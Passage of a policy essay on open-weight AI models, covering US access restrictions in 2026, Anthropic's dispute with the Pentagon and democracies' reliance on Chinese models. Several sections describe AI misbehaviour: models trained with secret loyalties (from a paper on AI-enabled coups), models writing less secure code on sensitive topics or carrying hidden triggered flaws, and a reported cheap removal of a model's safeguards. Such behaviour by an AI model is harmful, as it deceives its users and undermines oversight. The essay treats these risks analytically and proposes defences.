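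*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) goes much further, arguing from DeepSeek's success that open models have caught up with the frontier and that spending heavily on training no longer protects a company from competitors. The measured lag of about four months doesn't support the first claim. The second relies partly on a reported training cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek published that figure for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, and it excludes earlier research and experiments.

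Lee and colleagues also studied why people choose open models. They collected discussions from a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, covering March 2023 to January 2025, and read 134 of them closely. Members wanted privacy, reliability, control and a way round companies' restrictions. Confusing software put them off, as did the better performance of closed models, including in languages other than English. The members were enthusiasts, so a small business would probably find these difficulties worse. The language problem matters more to democracies such as Ukraine and Denmark than to the United States.

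Authoritarian economies can make the same savings. A bank in Moscow can automate its paperwork with the same model as a bank in Madrid, and it may gain more, because the Spanish bank could have bought access to Claude or ChatGPT instead, while Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in Russia or China. The signatories write that America will win by spreading AI through its factories, hospitals and farms. That would increase its relative advantage only if American businesses used the models better than Chinese businesses do. They may, but the letter contains no evidence of it. A stronger reason to think American releases do little for China's economy is that Chinese companies already have cheap Chinese models.

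Low prices also depend on someone continuing to pay for new models. Meta kept its best model closed in April, and the House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money. Businesses that save money by using open models give the developers little or nothing in return, so the supply of open models could shrink as more people come to rely on them.

### Allies that depend on American models

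Siemens and SAP of Germany and Nokia of Finland also signed the letter, although its title is about American leadership. Most democracies have no frontier developer, and their companies and ministries usually reach the best models through American servers. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 showed that this access can end suddenly.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. It banned foreign users, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass the safeguards of its Fable 5 model, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models could do the same. It turned off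 the models covered by the order for everyone instead of trying to separate foreign users from American ones.

Customers would also have had difficulty separating them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might break such an order if its internal software automatically passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

The government restricted access in other ways later in the year:

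| Start | Restriction | Who could still use the models | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At first nobody outside Anthropic, then over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies for Mythos | 30 June |
| Late June | Request to limit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Customers approved by the US government | By 8 July |
| Late September | Request not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute | American government testers | By 12 October |

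The companies and agencies that got Mythos back early were American, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), so allies came second even when access was returning. In July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Washington as deciding which NATO members could use the models most capable of hacking.

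The British case is the strangest, since the institute's job is to make models safer and it had helped to test Fable's safeguards. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing the Telegraph and Politico, says the White House wanted American officials to test American models first. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, but the US government reversed its position within weeks.

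Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks Europeans have overreacted. In Reiners' view, officials responded hastily to the supposed flaw in Fable with the only tool they had. A government that wanted to bully its allies could do so without shutting down its own most profitable companies. Reiners is probably right about the motive, but losing an AI model would harm a hospital whatever the motive.

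A better reason for calm is that the June order did limited damage. Anthropic's other models stayed available, as did OpenAI's and Google's. An open model would have been a poor replacement for Fable, because the best open models of early summer were roughly as good as the older Claude models that everyone could still use. Open weights would matter far more if Washington cut off a country completely, or for a year. The country could then use the best model it had downloaded, if it also had the chips to run the model and staff who had already tried it.

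European governments have asked for a promise that this won't happen. In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the AI supply chain, and Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration. According to Reiners, Viola mainly asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but went home without even an informal assurance. Reiners adds that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 summit in June, but this claim overlooks the return of Fable and GPT-5.6. The rules are still unclear, however. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration has not published its new framework for reviewing models, so outsiders can't tell whether it lets developers share models with foreign governments.

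Reiners proposes that the United States guarantee its allies access to American models. This would give allies better models than open release does, at no extra cost to them. But it would depend on later presidents keeping the promise, whereas nobody can take back an open model that is already stored on a server in Copenhagen.

Some countries are building national models instead. In Switzerland, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and code as well as the weights, so Swiss engineers can rebuild and correct the whole model. But Apertus is much weaker than the frontier models, so a Swiss company that needs the best programming assistant will still buy an American one.

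Ukraine has chosen a cheaper route. Its digital ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar are adapting Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, to Ukrainian. Google has already paid for the most expensive part of the work. Ukrainian agencies will be able to run the adapted model on their own machines, which matters because the country is at war and holds a lot of secret data. When the model becomes outdated, Ukraine will depend on Google or another developer to publish a new base model. But it can choose among several developers, and its existing model will keep working even if none of them publishes one.

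Both countries depend on American hardware. The Swiss trained Apertus on a supercomputer that uses Nvidia chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped the number of advanced chips Switzerland could import, but left it free to download any open model. Open weights therefore protect an ally from losing access to models, though Washington could still restrict its supply of chips.

Hostile governments gain the same independence. An open American model protects Denmark from a hasty US decision to cut off its access to American models, but it also weakens the restrictions the US government deliberately imposes on Iran. It helps Iran little while better Chinese models are available.

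### Influence abroad

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading open models "founded on American values". It argued that such models could become the global standard in parts of business and research, and so had geostrategic value. When OpenAI published gpt-oss two weeks later, it similarly wrote that broad access to capable open models made in the United States would help expand "democratic AI rails", suggesting infrastructure on which other countries would build their services.

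An essay for Just Security warns that Chinese open models could underlie much of the world's critical infrastructure and embed "techno-authoritarian" values in it. The essay urges Western governments to fund open models and use them in their own work.

Such claims don't distinguish commercial influence from political influence. Commercial influence is plausible. A programmer who learns to work with Gemma may go on to use Google's other products, and a ministry that has adapted one company's model may find it easier to adopt the next version. But these habits don't seem strong. Chinese developers began with Llama and mostly replaced it with their own models within two years. Lee and colleagues cite a study that describes users of open models as nomads who move to whichever new model scores best.

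It is much less clear that models spread political values. A model does reflect its developer's choices. Stanley (2025), in *Open vs. Closed*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), recalls that people quickly caught DeepSeek's models avoiding subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. But the American company Perplexity then retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove the censorship. Stanley notes that nobody knows how thorough such retraining is, but the example suggests that open weights are a poor way to impose values on anyone who objects to them.

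The same is true of American models in hostile hands. The Russian propagandists behind CopyCop probably used Llama, and the Chinese researchers behind ChatBIT certainly did, but neither group became more democratic. Ordinary users who never modify a model might be easier to influence. Researchers could test this by following people who start using an American or a Chinese model and checking whether the two groups' political opinions diverge. The Action Plan, OpenAI's announcement and the Just Security essay cite no such study.

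The essay also gives a good historical reason for doubt. In the 1990s, Western leaders expected the internet to loosen the Communist Party's control of China. President Clinton said that openness would make it hard for the government to "stand in the way". Instead, the Party adopted the internet, censored it and became stronger. The internet was a largely American technology, but using it did not make China's government adopt American values.

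American open models could still win influence in a more modest way, by giving allies less reason to look elsewhere. Closed models give Washington more leverage, because it can threaten to withdraw them, but allies resent this. Reiners says the EU and Canada are now looking for alternatives to American AI, and fears that Europeans may find cheap Chinese open models irresistible. In November, EU countries objected when Washington tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that they found its definitions vague and worried about their freedom to make their own regulations. A good American open model wouldn't settle that dispute, but the United States could offer it without conditions. It would have to be about as good as the Chinese models, and Amazon's Ergo is not yet that good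 at most programming work.

### Concentrated power at home

A democracy's own government or companies can also endanger it. Stanley asks whether language models will turn out like nuclear power, which needs central control, or like solar power, which people can install on their roofs. Stanley's case for the solar comparison rests partly on open models. They spread knowledge of how to build AI, which makes it less likely that one company or government will dominate the technology, and they let outsiders look for bias, censorship and deliberate traps. If a closed model has such faults, only its owner can correct them.

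Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. If AI can do their work, a president or the head of an AI company might need very few people. The paper identifies three main risks: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems trained to have secret loyalties, and exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's.

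Open weights help most against exclusive access. If courts, newspapers and opposition parties can all use a model nearly as good as the president's, the president's staff will find it harder to outwit them. Outsiders could also examine an open model for secret loyalties, though they might not find them. But open weights could make it easier for a government to create a model that is openly loyal to one person, because it can train its own copy without a company watching. A lag of several months behind the best closed models could also be long enough for a coup, particularly if AI is improving quickly at the time.

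The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares the owner of an open model to a free yeoman and the customer of a closed one to a serf, but it is neutral on whether to restrict open models. It predicts that criminals will sooner or later use them for a serious attack, and that governments will then panic and ban them. If that is right, open models are an unreliable protection against a power grab, since a government that wanted to seize power could use the attack as an excuse to ban them.

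The events of June 2026 are mild evidence for the concern about exclusive access. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Federal officials briefly decided which American companies could use OpenAI's newest model. Their purpose, to have the model tested, was reasonable, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they lifted the limits once the Commerce Department had tested it. A less scrupulous administration could use the same power to reward its friends. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that, until Congress acts, American developers' main products can be suspended with little warning.

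### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, is the best real-world test of whether suppliers of closed models protect democracy. Claude had been the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks. Anthropic allowed the armed forces to use it for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

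Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. Dario Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems and label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term meant for companies tied to America's adversaries. He refused the demand. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes his argument that some AI-driven mass surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with the technology. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter confirming the designation. Amodei said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, and he offered to keep supplying the models cheaply while the military replaced them.

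The refusal caused problems for the government. According to Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, users struggled to remove Claude from important systems, and in late October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers. OpenAI reached an agreement within days of the breakdown. In August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's internal AI site, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Toh and Mullins think the new agreements give the military more control over how it uses the models. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that the military worked closely with all the main American developers, including Anthropic.

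One company's refusal could therefore delay the government and force it to argue its case in public, but could not stop it from using another supplier's model. A refusal would be a much stronger check if every capable supplier joined in.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government may punish a supplier for refusing. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one version of the designation and found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility of a restricted model shutting down during a military operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront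 enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Open weights would have made the dispute unnecessary. Grogan argues that a government with its own copy of a model doesn't depend on a supplier's policies, finances or staff, and counts this as a great advantage. It is one for a commander who worries about a model refusing an order, but Americans who worry about mass surveillance lose a company that might have said no. OpenAI's conditions for using gpt-oss require little more than obeying the law, so with that model the Pentagon already has roughly what it demanded from Anthropic. An agency probably wouldn't need a frontier model to sort through millions of private messages.

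This is a serious objection to the claim that open models protect democracy at home, but it isn't a strong argument for relying on closed ones. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and they could change their two exceptions at any time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, complained that one private company should not set rules for the armed forces. Amodei agrees that companies should stay out of operational decisions. A law against mass surveillance would bind the government whichever kind of model it used, and courts could enforce it. However, a government secretly running its own model would be harder to catch than one that had to ask a supplier.

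### Who has the computers

The cost of hardware is also a problem for the argument that open models are a check on power. Lee and colleagues cite Widder and colleagues' argument that even the most open releases don't democratise AI research, because that research still requires the computing power of a large data centre. Stanley accepts that the future of AI depends partly on whether people can run models on local machines. Few newspapers or civil-liberties groups could afford the chips that Kimi K3 needs. Most would have to rent them, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and a government could pressure those companies as easily as it could pressure OpenAI.

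Renting servers to run an open model is still safer than depending on a closed model. A group that loses its cloud provider can move the same model to another provider, perhaps in another country, while a customer that Anthropic drops has to start again with a different model. Smaller open models also run on a laptop and are good enough for searching documents or drafting a legal complaint.

Open weights don't reduce differences in computing power. A government agency with thousands of chips can run hundreds of copies of K3 at once, day and night, while a local newspaper might run a much weaker model on a single machine. Although both can download K3, the newspaper can't read everything the agency writes in the way the agency can read everyone's messages.

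## Democracies' reliance on Chinese open models

A newspaper or hospital that wants the most capable open model must now use a Chinese one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairmen of two US House committees reported in November that the best American open model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models. American companies could regain the lead in a day by publishing the better models they keep closed.

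### Why Chinese companies publish

Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, says that Chinese developers "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share". *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila, quotes Lee and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. In March 2024, before Moonshot had published any weights, Yang said that a company with the leading model would very likely be irrational to give it away, but that laggards might do so. By August 2025, Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and Yang was saying that open weights help a company find customers who want to build products on its model.

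Zhipu also switched to open models. It kept its main model closed in 2024, but its managers concluded from DeepSeek's R1 that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money by selling hosted access. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) also quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, as saying that Americans would not send their requests to a Chinese company's servers, so Zhipu had to publish its models to enter the American market at all. Li's explanation suggests that Western distrust of China is one reason Chinese models are open.

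These models are expensive to develop, yet they are released for free. Kotasthane and colleagues put the cost of a frontier open model in 2026 at about $200 million. They also mention DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1, which covers only the extra training that turned the existing V3 model into R1. The state pays part of these costs. For example, some provincial governments give developers vouchers for 20 to 50% of the cloud computing they use for training.

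Analysts disagree about whether a shortage of chips also pushes Chinese companies to publish their models. Webster thinks it does, because a start-up with few chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. Kotasthane and colleagues reply that Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese company and also publishes the most, while smaller companies have often tried to keep their models closed. This is a good argument against chip shortages as the general explanation, but a shortage could still help explain why Moonshot publishes, since it ran short of capacity within three days of launching Kimi K3. Alibaba is also an imperfect example, because it kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed earlier in 2026 before publishing its best weights again with Qwen 3.8.

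### What Beijing gains

The Chinese government has gained prestige. Webster thinks R1 showed that China was closer to the American frontier than most foreigners, and probably many Chinese officials, had believed. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". China also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization there with 29 founding members, and Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries.

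China has also gained users, though they are worth less to it than their number suggests. Alibaba hopes that people who start with a free Qwen model will rent its servers, and its cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of that growth to developers who build on Qwen. But a foreign company can run Qwen on American servers without paying Alibaba.

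Some Chinese scholars expect open models to give China influence over technical standards. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor who predicts that countries using Chinese models will "naturally accept" the standards and rules that come with them. However, it isn't obvious which Chinese rules a Brazilian company would adopt by downloading a model. The benefit to Chinese chipmakers is more concrete. Once the weights are public, any of them can tune its hardware and software to the model, which weakens the advantage Nvidia has from its own software. But a Chinese laboratory could also give its weights to Huawei privately.

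The claim that Chinese models push down American prices is easier to believe. A speaker in Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. Many customers will settle for that, so American developers may have to charge less, which would leave them less money to train their next models. So far they don't seem short of money. In 2025, America's four biggest technology companies put $350 billion or more into AI, compared with less than $40 billion from similar Chinese companies, according to figures that Cheung and Wang cite. Cheaper AI also helps other American companies that use it, which partly offsets any loss to Anthropic or OpenAI.

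### How Beijing might restrict releases

In his July speech, Xi qualified his support for open models by also calling for AI to be secure and controllable. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) quotes his request for "early warning and emergency response systems". Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control but hasn't decided how to balance them.

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from 8 July, reports that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu over the previous month. According to unnamed sources, they discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, including some unreleased ones. The limits might apply only to future models, and the sources didn't know whether they would ever take effect. Two of them said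 that Chinese officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos and feared that Washington might use it against China.

In August, Webster predicted that Beijing would stop open releases only if they created a security risk that outweighed the benefits and that it couldn't reduce in other ways. Possible triggers include a serious cyberattack or proof that a model could help someone make a new pathogen. Chinese officials may also think they have time, since American laboratories are some months ahead and will probably encounter new dangers first. Webster wondered whether Beijing would accept the spread of a model as capable as Mythos. Within weeks, the government let Zhipu publish the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

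On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models and agents (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The proposed list also covered biomedicine and solar power. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026). Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models openly and license them abroad. The account said companies could continue their commercial activities "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

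Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the proposal has not stopped strong open releases. But a registration system would give Beijing a routine way to refuse a release. The system resembles a scheme that the legal scholar Chen Bing suggested in May at a Supreme People's Court round table. Under Chen's scheme, developers of basic models would only have to file paperwork, frontier models would need a security assessment, and companies would generally not publish the most sensitive models.

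*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the proposed controls cover the transfer of models abroad but not foreigners' use of Chinese apps, websites and hosted models. If Beijing enforced the controls strictly, a Danish company could still send its documents to DeepSeek's servers but might not be able to run DeepSeek's next model on its own servers. That would be the worst outcome for democracies, because their companies would lose the independence that open weights give them and expose more of their data.

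### How much people in democracies use Chinese models

The most common measures suggest wide adoption but are hard to interpret. The House chairmen say that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models. Download counts include downloads by people in China and copies that nobody uses. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in which Chinese open models' share of traffic rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may be unusually quick to try cheap new ones.

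*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides a more independent measure. Dunivin searched 21 million scientific articles for mentions of language models and used trained classifiers to separate the models researchers had used from those they had only mentioned. This left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Papers that used a single family of models are the most informative because their authors had to choose one, while authors comparing models tend to include everything. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these single-family papers used an open model, and half of those used Qwen.

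Much of the demand for Chinese models came from China. Dunivin estimated the following shares of single-family papers for 2026, after adjusting for other differences between the papers:

| Authors | Used a Chinese open model | Used another open model |
|---|---|---|
| At Chinese institutions | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No visible link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Researchers with no visible link to China were therefore twice as likely to use an open model from another country as a Chinese one, and more than 70% of them used a closed model. Not all of these researchers work in democracies, and because papers appear months after the research, the figures probably understate current use of Chinese models. Even so, they suggest that download counts exaggerate how far democracies rely on those models. Businesses may differ from scientists, but they seldom disclose which models they use.

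### The House report

The two House committees investigated three businesses. In April 2026, they wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and in July they added the delivery company DoorDash. All three provided documents and briefed the committees' staff. The investigators also received classified briefings and met AI developers, researchers and federal agencies. On 20 November they published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report with a separate classified annex.

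The report is by the committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. Both are Republicans, and their party held the majority in the House, so the committees' Democrats may not share the report's conclusions. The chairmen call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". The committees presumably chose these companies because they already suspected them of using Chinese models, so the cases can't show how common such use is.

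IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main findings:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said that replacing one of these models, which was part of a larger system, could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
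- Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on one from Moonshot. The public found out only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, so, as the chairmen point out, spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use Chinese models. The lack of payment is also evidence against the idea that Beijing profits much from this use, at least for now.

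In the foreword, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the China committee compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen think AI models could be even harder to remove, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products without revealing where it came from.

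Composer 2 is good evidence for that last point, but the comparison with Huawei is otherwise weak. A telephone company needs its supplier for updates and repairs, which gives the supplier continuing access to the network, while a downloaded model needs no connection to its developer. Replacing a model is also usually cheaper than replacing a radio on a mast. DoorDash's answer suggests that a company can drop most Chinese models in an afternoon, though a few are difficult to replace.

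In their wider case, the chairmen combine several dangers that need different remedies. A company can avoid some, but not all, of these dangers by running the model on its own machines or retraining it.

### Political bias in the answers

Chinese regulators require public AI services to follow censorship rules, and developers train some of those rules into their models. Sarah Cook, a researcher on China, describes three recent European studies of the results in an article for CEPA, an American think tank.

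| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service | Asked DeepSeek about Estonia's security, the war in Ukraine and the safety of Chinese technology | DeepSeek left out important facts and added official Chinese positions |
| Policy Genome, a non-profit organisation | Put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models from different countries | DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several answers in Russian were misleading or endorsed Kremlin claims |
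| A study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency | Tested Chinese models and models built on them, from ten companies | No company's models were completely free of Chinese "information guidance" |

When the Estonians asked about the killings in Bucha, for instance, DeepSeek referred vaguely to international concerns and added that China had always supported peace and dialogue. Researchers also got Qwen to reveal instructions to keep answers about China "positive and constructive" but answers about the United States neutral and objective.

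These studies show that the bias extends beyond familiar subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan, but they don't show how large it is. Seven questions are very few. DeepSeek may also have picked up Kremlin claims from its Russian training text, without anyone in Beijing intending it. Cook doesn't report whether the other five models did the same in Russian, or whether the Estonians used a downloaded copy of DeepSeek or the company's own service, which may filter answers further.

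Self-hosting removes a developer's filters but leaves any restrictions in the weights. The Swedish-funded study is the most useful here because it included models that other companies had built on Chinese ones. It found that retraining reduced the restrictions on subjects related to China, but traces remained in English, Japanese, Hindi and other languages.

How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Summarising complaints about a broken boiler leaves few opportunities for propaganda. A school or newspaper that wants a model to answer questions about history has more reason to worry, and should test it in every language its students or readers use. Testing only in English would have missed most of what Policy Genome found.

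### Insecure code and hidden behaviour

The chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject. For example, a programmer writing software for a Tibetan charity might get code with more security flaws than one writing the same software for a bakery.

This needn't be sabotage, since training a model to react badly to certain subjects may also affect how it writes programs about them. More alarmingly, a developer could deliberately train a model to insert a flaw, or misbehave in some other way, when it meets a secret signal. Bot Mutiny, whose reading of the House report covered the first 20 or so pages, mentions no example of such a trap. But a well-made one would be very hard to find, since a tester who doesn't know the signal will see only normal behaviour.

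Self-hosting doesn't remove a flaw like this, because the flaw is in the weights. Retraining might weaken it, but the company could never be sure it was gone. The best defence is to treat code the model writes like code from an unknown contractor, by having people and other software check it before use and denying the model passwords it doesn't need. A company can also give the model the same programming task with and without sensitive words and compare the results.

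Anysphere has the most serious problem of the three companies in the House investigation. Its customers use Cursor to write their own software, so one weakness could end up in thousands of products. Anysphere trained the Moonshot model further, which may have reduced this risk. Customers who didn't know that the model was partly Chinese had no particular reason to check for this kind of weakness.

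### Data reaching China

The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* reports that the committees, in their April letter to Airbnb, also argued that reliance on Chinese technology could expose "sensitive prompts". This is a serious concern for anyone who uses DeepSeek's app or sends requests to Moonshot's servers, because the company can read the requests and the Chinese government can demand them.

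Self-hosting removes nearly all of the risk of user data going to China, whether or not the model is retrained. Weights are a file of numbers and cannot send data unless other software lets them. The chairmen accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the danger of user data going directly to China. Some risk remains when a company uses a model as an agent with internet access, because a hidden fault could make it send data out. The company can prevent that by limiting which addresses the agent can reach, as it should with an American model too.

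Users may not know whether an American website that offers "Kimi K3" runs its own copy or passes their requests to Moonshot. They have to trust what the website's operator tells them.

### Losing the next version

Nobody can withdraw a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, but it will become outdated. Airbnb could probably keep summarising calls with it for years, while a security team stuck with GLM-5.2 might already be facing attackers with the much stronger GLM-5.3.

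Kotasthane and colleagues expect China to begin restricting releases around late 2028, perhaps by publishing models abroad later than at home. They think restrictions will become attractive once a few companies dominate the Chinese market, foreign users find it hard to switch to other models, and free models can't push prices any lower. The export controls proposed in October 2026 suggest restrictions could come sooner, although the proposal hadn't stopped releases by early December.

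Companies could also close their models for their own reasons, or charge for more uses of them. Webster notes that with Qwen 3.8, Alibaba followed Moonshot in seeking a share of revenue from other companies that host the model. The chairmen conclude that what is cheap to adopt "can become costly to depend on".

Users who host a Chinese model themselves can keep only the version they have. Retraining can keep it useful for a narrow task but won't make it as capable as next year's model. The damage from losing Chinese releases would depend mostly on the alternatives. If Chinese companies stopped publishing tomorrow, users in democracies could switch to American models with some extra cost and trouble and, by Raschka's figures, lose about three months of progress. They would lose much more if, by the time the releases stopped, free Chinese models had discouraged American and European companies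 from publishing their own.

### Bans, purchasing rules and disclosure

A ban on using Chinese models would be the most drastic response. Amodei is right that banning American businesses from using them would not stop bad actors, since a hacker in Pyongyang could still download GLM-5.3. According to the House report, removing the model's safeguards cost about $4,400 and reduced its refusals of harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

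But Amodei's objection is about misuse, and most of the risks of reliance fall on legitimate businesses. A ban would protect them from biased answers and insecure code, but it would do little to protect the data of companies that already host the models themselves. It also wouldn't protect companies from losing future versions, because the ban itself would cut them off immediately. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes industry experts who say that restrictions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but the chairmen themselves accept that companies choose these models partly because they are cheap.

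The chairmen's 12 recommendations stop short of a general ban. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, work on federal contracts and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for federal exceptions. These are the places where a hidden flaw could do most harm, and the restrictions would not affect Airbnb. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, gives a reason not to leave such choices to utilities. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports him saying that companies and utilities will always ignore security to get a lower initial cost.

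Purchasing rules only work if buyers know which models are in the products they buy. A federal contractor could have used Composer 2 without realising that Moonshot had made the base model. The chairmen therefore propose a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. CEPA's article also calls for developers to disclose their base models. Disclosure seems the most useful of the restrictions, since it costs little and lets each customer decide how much testing to do.

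A model's origin is not always easy to define, though. The "DeepSeek-70B" that a PLA laboratory wanted to run was probably a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama. It would count as American under a rule based on who trained the original weights, but as Chinese under one based on who last changed them. Developers could also evade a rule based on origin by training a new model on a Chinese model's answers and describing it as their own work.

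Governments can also test the models and publish the results. In its budget for 2026, Congress gave the standards agency NIST $10 million to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate how far they lag American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). Small companies would benefit most, because they can't afford to examine each new version of Qwen themselves.

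### Paying for an alternative

The chairmen's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. This would partly address all four risks and, unlike a ban, would give companies something to switch to. It would have to compete on price as well as quality, since the companies in the investigation often preferred Chinese models even when they could have used American ones.

On 1 September 2026, a US House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), describes as a way to make American open models easier to build and use. The bill would require the Commerce Department to identify obstacles to these models and develop policies to help them compete. The department would also have to assess foreign adversaries' models for risks to personal data, supply chains, accuracy and national security, and publish a comparison of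 their cost and performance with those of American open models.

Evans's summary mentions no money for training models. Better information could help, but American open models mainly lack a company or government willing to pay for them repeatedly. One frontier model, at about $200 million, would cost far less than the programme to replace Huawei's equipment, but it would be out of date within a year or so, and the government would then have to pay for another.

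The bill counts only models from US persons as "qualified", so it would not promote Mistral's French models or Switzerland's Apertus. This makes more sense as industrial policy than as security policy, because an American hospital worried about Chinese code should be nearly as happy with a French model as an American one. After the events of June, other democracies also have reason to be wary of depending on Washington. Kotasthane and colleagues advise India to use models from several countries, avoid dependence on either American or Chinese ones, and concentrate its own spending on applications, industrial data and fine-tuning. This is probably the best protection available to a country that can't afford a frontier model every year, and open weights from any source make it easier.
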